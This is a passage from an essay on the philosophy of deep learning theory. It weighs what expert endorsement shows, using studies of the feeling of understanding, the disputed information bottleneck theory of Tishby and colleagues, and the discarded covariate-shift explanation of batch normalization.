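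### From average loss to particular tasks

People who pay for a larger model usually care more about whether it can do particular things, such as answer chemistry questions, than about its average loss. A model can gain such an ability while its average loss barely changes. If a skill affects one token in 10,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.0005.

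In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how the task is scored. Steady improvement on single tokens can look abrupt if an answer counts only when every token is right. On ten-token answers, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent.

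Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and each wrong answer at most 0.1, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 0.3 but one wrong answer 0.4. Its loss on the right answer is lower, yet it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, we need to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, and the loss doesn't include them.

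Some forecasts have worked nevertheless. In 2024 the developers of Meta's Llama 3 predicted its score on a set of school science questions. They first predicted the loss on the correct answers from the amount of computation, then predicted accuracy from that loss. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of computation and was only slightly too low. But when Nicholas Lourie and two co-authors reviewed published results on many tasks in 2025, they found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. So even a forecaster with a reliable law for the average loss has to check for each task whether the score will follow it.

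## What the endorsement of experts shows

A company can check a scaling law against its next training run, but there is no comparable check on whether a theory gives understanding. People therefore often ask whether specialists think it does. The answer could matter for three different reasons:

- Endorsement by specialists makes a theory a source of understanding.
- Endorsement is evidence that a theory gives understanding, as a doctor's opinion is evidence of an illness.
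- Endorsement shows only that specialists feel they understand.

The first claim is hard to believe. Most chemists in 1770 accepted that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. If accepting a theory were enough to understand something, those chemists would have understood fire and then stopped understanding it when Lavoisier changed their minds. De Regt and Dieks also make intelligibility depend on scientists' skills, but they require scientists to foresee a theory's consequences. We can check whether scientists can do this without asking how they feel about the theory.

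Whether the second or the third claim is right depends on how well specialists distinguish theories that will hold up from those that won't. Suppose 20 of 100 new theories will hold up, and specialists praise 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. They will praise 16 theories that hold up and 32 that don't, so a praised theory has a one in three chance of holding up, compared with one in five for new theories overall. If specialists praised both kinds equally often, the chance for a praised theory would still be one in five, and we would learn only how specialists felt about it.

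### Experiments on the feeling of understanding

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. In their first study, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a few of the devices work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and they fell further after the students had to answer a question that requires real understanding, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.

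In later studies, confidence fell much less, or not at all, when people had to name capital cities, describe procedures or retell the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overestimated their understanding most for devices with many visible parts and few hidden ones, perhaps because seeing the parts feels like knowing how they work. The chain of springs and blocks is easy to picture in full, so it may also lead people to overestimate their understanding.

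None of those students was an expert on zips. But Matthew Fisher and Keil reported in 2016 that university graduates made the same mistake about topics in the subject they had studied, apparently because they hadn't noticed how much they had forgotten.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant detail can produce the feeling of understanding. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Some explanations also mentioned the brain area involved, which added nothing to the logic. The 81 adults with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, but mentioning the brain made the bad ones seem much better to them. It also influenced 22 students on a neuroscience course, even after a term of teaching. The 48 experts, who had degrees in the field or were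 studying for them, did not rate bad explanations higher when the irrelevant neuroscience was included, and they rated good explanations lower.

Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. In several sciences, people preferred explanations that referred to smaller parts or to a more fundamental science, even when the reference was irrelevant. An effective theory of deep learning might therefore seem worse than it is because it leaves out the smaller parts, or better than it is if it borrows the language of physics. The experiments didn't test how specialists in deep learning respond to either feature.

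### Whether training makes the feeling reliable

J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, because two well-known biases can produce it. An outcome seems more predictable in hindsight than it was, so a story that leads up to it seems to explain it. People are also overconfident about what they know. Craver, in his 2007 book on explanation in neuroscience, warns that we often can't tell the pleasure of understanding from the pleasure of misunderstanding. Salmon saw the opposite danger too, that people may be dissatisfied with a perfectly good explanation. Landau's objection to Abrikosov's vortices suggests that this can happen to the best physicists.

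Stephen Grimm replied to Trout that the sense of understanding can still be reliable in people whose background beliefs are accurate. This fits Weisberg's experts, who knew enough to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant to the explanations. Daniel Kahneman, who had documented many errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled firefighters, agreed in 2009 that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the subject contains regularities that people can learn and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Chess masters meet both conditions, but people who forecast politics many years ahead do not.

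People who train networks get much more feedback on what works than on why it works. A bad learning rate can ruin a run within minutes, but a technique stays useful even if everyone is wrong about why it works. We should therefore trust specialists more about whether a network will train than about whether a theory explains its success.

### The information bottleneck

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, described training by the mutual information between each layer's signals and the input, and between those signals and the correct label. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their main task had 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so a layer that identified the exact pattern would hold 12 bits about the input (2¹² = 4,096). The label was yes or no, which takes only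 about one bit.

In their account, a good layer keeps what helps to predict the label and discards the rest. It minimizes

(information about the input) − β × (information about the label)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. If β is 10, it is worth discarding 5 bits about the input as long as this loses less than half a bit about the label. Tishby and two collaborators had published this trade-off, the information bottleneck, in 1999.

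Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with up to seven small hidden layers, the widest with 12 neurons, and repeated their calculations for 50 random starts. They reported that training has a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lose information about the input. They proposed that compression happens because, once the training error is small, the random variation between batches outweighs the average gradient, so the weights drift randomly and irrelevant details are erased. They believed that this compression was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

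This is an ambitious effective theory. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the two quantities order parameters, as in Landau's theory of phase transitions, and considered it practically meaningless to interpret single neurons. They had studied only small networks, but they were convinced that their observations were general and expected the transitions to be sharper in larger networks.

### What specialists said in 2017

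Tishby presented the work in Berlin in June 2017. On its web page, now part of ELSC's *In memoriam*, his laboratory announced that people had noticed the theory "at last!" It credited the talk with prompting Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017). In that article, Alex Alemi of Google said the idea could be very important for future research on neural networks. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that as a general principle of learning it "somehow smells right".

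The best-known reaction, which people have since cited as praise for the theory, came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton emailed Tishby that the talk was extremely interesting and that he would have to listen to it another 10,000 times to really understand it. He added that it was rare to hear a really original idea that "may be the answer to a really major puzzle". He endorsed the idea as original and promising, but he said he didn't yet fully understand it, and he didn't say it was correct. In an interview published by AIhub, he gave a different explanation of why oversized networks generalize, saying "it's basically early stopping", which means ending training before the network fits too much of the noise.

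Some readers were less cautious. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017), Adrian Colyer wrote that the paper fully justified the excitement. Nine days later, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), he told readers about an anonymous conference submission that criticized the findings, and called it an important update.

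### Experiments against the theory

Andrew Saxe and six co-authors wrote that submission, which appeared at a conference in 2018. The updated version, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), tested three claims: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalization, and that random batches cause compression.

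Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the original result with the original code. The neurons in that network used the tanh function, which squeezes every signal into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which is flat only for negative signals, the layers' information about the input rose throughout training. They saw the same difference in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with other ways of estimating information.

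The compression appeared because large weights push a neuron's signals into the same few bins. To get finite values for the information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each signal into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and treated signals in the same bin as identical. Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(wx), where the input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the weight w is 0.01, every signal is close to zero and falls into one of the two middle bins, which gives one bit of information. If w is 1, the signals spread across all the bins and give about 4.9 bits. If w is 100, nearly all of them fall into the two end bins, and the information drops to little more than one bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls.

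The network itself does not do this binning. Without it, the neuron's output would determine x exactly, however large w was. In the original task, a layer would keep all 12 bits as long as no two patterns produced identical signals. The compression in the graphs therefore came partly from how the researchers chose to measure it.

Saxe and colleagues then looked for a link between compression and generalization, and found every combination:

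| Network | Did it compress? | Did it generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Yes | Well |
| Tanh, with only 30 per cent of the data | Yes | Less well, with some overfitting |
| ReLU, and a linear network | No | Well |
| Another linear network | No | Badly |

To test the third claim, they trained networks on all the data at every step, so that the updates had no randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from steady to noisy gradients did occur in ordinary training, but it also occurred in networks that didn't compress.

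Changing the neurons' activation function is an intervention in Woodward's sense. It removed the compression but left good generalization, so compression isn't necessary for generalization. However, part of the original idea survived. In a task where 30 inputs mattered and 70 were noise, a linear network did lose information about the noise. This happened while the network was learning the useful inputs, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input still showed no compression.

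### The defence and the theory's present standing

Tishby had already answered Saxe's doubts in Quanta Magazine, saying that Saxe's networks differed from standard architectures and that he and his student had since seen the same two phases in a network with 330,000 connections. The point about architectures is weak against the ReLU result, because ReLU was the more common choice in practice. On the conference's review site, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also objected that their critics had measured information badly and that ReLU networks do compress. Saxe and colleagues reply that better estimation can't settle the matter, because their linear networks didn't compress even when information was calculated exactly, given an assumed amount of noise.

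Later results were mixed. Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the width, depth and other features of convolutional networks and never saw a compression phase. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that other researchers did find compression in ReLU networks when the task contained irrelevant information, and in VGG16, a large convolutional network. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that the theory's claims hold for a deep variational information bottleneck network. This support is weaker than it sounds, because such networks have built-in noise and train on a version of the bottleneck trade-off.

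Reviewers of this literature have mostly sided with the critics or declined to choose. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the findings inconsistent. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Bernhard Geiger's review found the absence of compression more likely, and that another group saw compression consistently only in the output layer. Spiridonov and colleagues also cite Geiger for the finding that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results.

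The theory has not disappeared. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates it using synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs taken together, and claims to find clear compression phases where the standard version fails. This may be a better theory, but it can't vindicate the praise of 2017, which was for a different quantity. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats the training of language models as lossy compression, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) credits the bottleneck with continuing to inspire research. The latter also says that the unclear link between compression and generalization undermines the theory as a causal explanation. The 2017 paper itself had an odd career for such a celebrated work. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, his dissertation, still listed it among manuscripts not yet published in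 a peer-reviewed venue. (The paper spelled his name Schwartz-Ziv.)

### A statistical account of explanation

Räz, a philosopher, uses the theory for a different purpose in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022). He connects it with an account of explanation that Salmon developed in 1971, before Salmon came to think that explanations must identify causes. Salmon proposed sorting cases into groups until no further relevant division changes the probability of the outcome within a group. Philosophers call the result a homogeneous partition. Suppose that 90 per cent of photographs with floppy ears show dogs but only 20 per cent of the others do, and that the colour of the background makes no difference. The explanation then includes floppy ears but not the background.

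Statisticians have a similar concept, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the coarsest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the outcome. Räz proves that the two concepts are equivalent. The information bottleneck generalizes minimal sufficient statistics by allowing the summary to omit some relevant information so that it can be simpler. If networks implicitly solve the bottleneck problem, they sort their inputs roughly as Salmon's explanations do. Räz describes the resulting kind of explanation as general, mathematical and "subcausal".

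Räz's proof doesn't depend on whether training has two phases, but its application to real networks is less secure. He knew of the criticism and lists the 2018 paper in his references. A layer that keeps nearly all the information about the input can still be sufficient, since it has lost nothing relevant, but it isn't minimal, just as sorting the photographs by both ears and background wouldn't be.

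The flagpole is also a problem for Salmon's account. The account gives the right result for the barometer, because once we know the air pressure, the reading no longer changes the probability of a storm. But the length of a pole's shadow changes the probability of the pole's height just as much as the height changes the probability of the length. I therefore think Räz's account can show which differences between inputs are relevant to a network's answers, but not, by itself, what causes those answers.

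### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. For each neuron, the method subtracts the batch's average signal and divides by the standard deviation, so signals of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. It then multiplies the results by one trainable number and adds another. One image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps with batch normalization than without it.

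Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalization to reducing internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs that occurs because the layers before it are learning too. Normalizing the signals should keep their distribution steady, so that later layers don't have to keep readjusting. The explanation is easy to follow, and many researchers repeated it. In a prize speech at a machine learning conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi complained that the field treated it as established without a theorem or an experiment to show that batch normalization reduces the shift or that reducing the shift speeds up training.

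In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and three co-authors trained a network with batch normalization but added random noise after each normalized layer, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the signals' distributions less steady than in a network without batch normalization. If batch normalization helped by steadying these distributions, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and better than the one without. The researchers also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated, and found that batch normalization often didn't reduce this change.

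They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient better predicts how the loss will change over a longer step. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a mathematical result that supports this in certain situations. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another proposal, that batch normalization in residual networks leads the signal to bypass most layers at the start of training. So researchers had good evidence against the first explanation before they had agreed on a replacement.

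The old explanation persisted after the experiments against it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) still called internal covariate shift a known issue for deep networks, though it presented the link with batch normalization as a hypothesis of the method's creators. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why the mistake lasted. Everyone who tried batch normalization quickly saw that it worked, but this feedback could not correct their beliefs about why, because the method would have worked just as well whatever they believed.

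### When endorsement carries weight

How much several endorsements show depends first on whether they are independent. In the earlier example, praise from one specialist raised a theory's chance of holding up from one in five to one in three. If a second specialist with the same record judges the theory separately and also praises it, the chance rises to one in two. If the second praises it because the first did, the chance stays at one in three, and a hundred endorsements of that kind may be little more evidence than one. For example, much of the praise for the information bottleneck followed from one talk, and most people who mentioned covariate shift had probably taken the explanation from one paper or from someone who had read it.

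Endorsement also carries more weight when the people who give it have tested the theory's predictions or stand to lose something if they are wrong. A company that uses μP to set the learning rate of a very large model risks the cost of the run on that calculation. This is good evidence that the rule for learning rates works, although the company doesn't need to care whether the derivation correctly explains why. By contrast, Hinton risked nothing when he called a talk interesting.

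There is almost no expert endorsement of the spring–block theory to assess. No specialist outside the group that developed it appears to have published a judgement, favourable or unfavourable, of whether it explains anything. Its publication and a citation show only that some researchers thought it worth attention, and the Basel press release isn't independent.

The best evidence would be that specialists who know a theory can predict results it was not fitted to. For the spring–block theory, one could choose 30 new combinations of architecture, noise and nonlinearity, including some outside the published phase diagram, and ask specialists to predict before training whether each load curve will be concave, straight or convex. If the three shapes were equally common, guessing would get about 10 right. Specialists who got 25 right would know something, but they might have learned it from years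 of training networks, so the test needs a second group with the same experience who have never seen the theory. If the first group did much better, especially on combinations outside the published diagram, the theory would have given them a predictive ability that their praise for it could not demonstrate.
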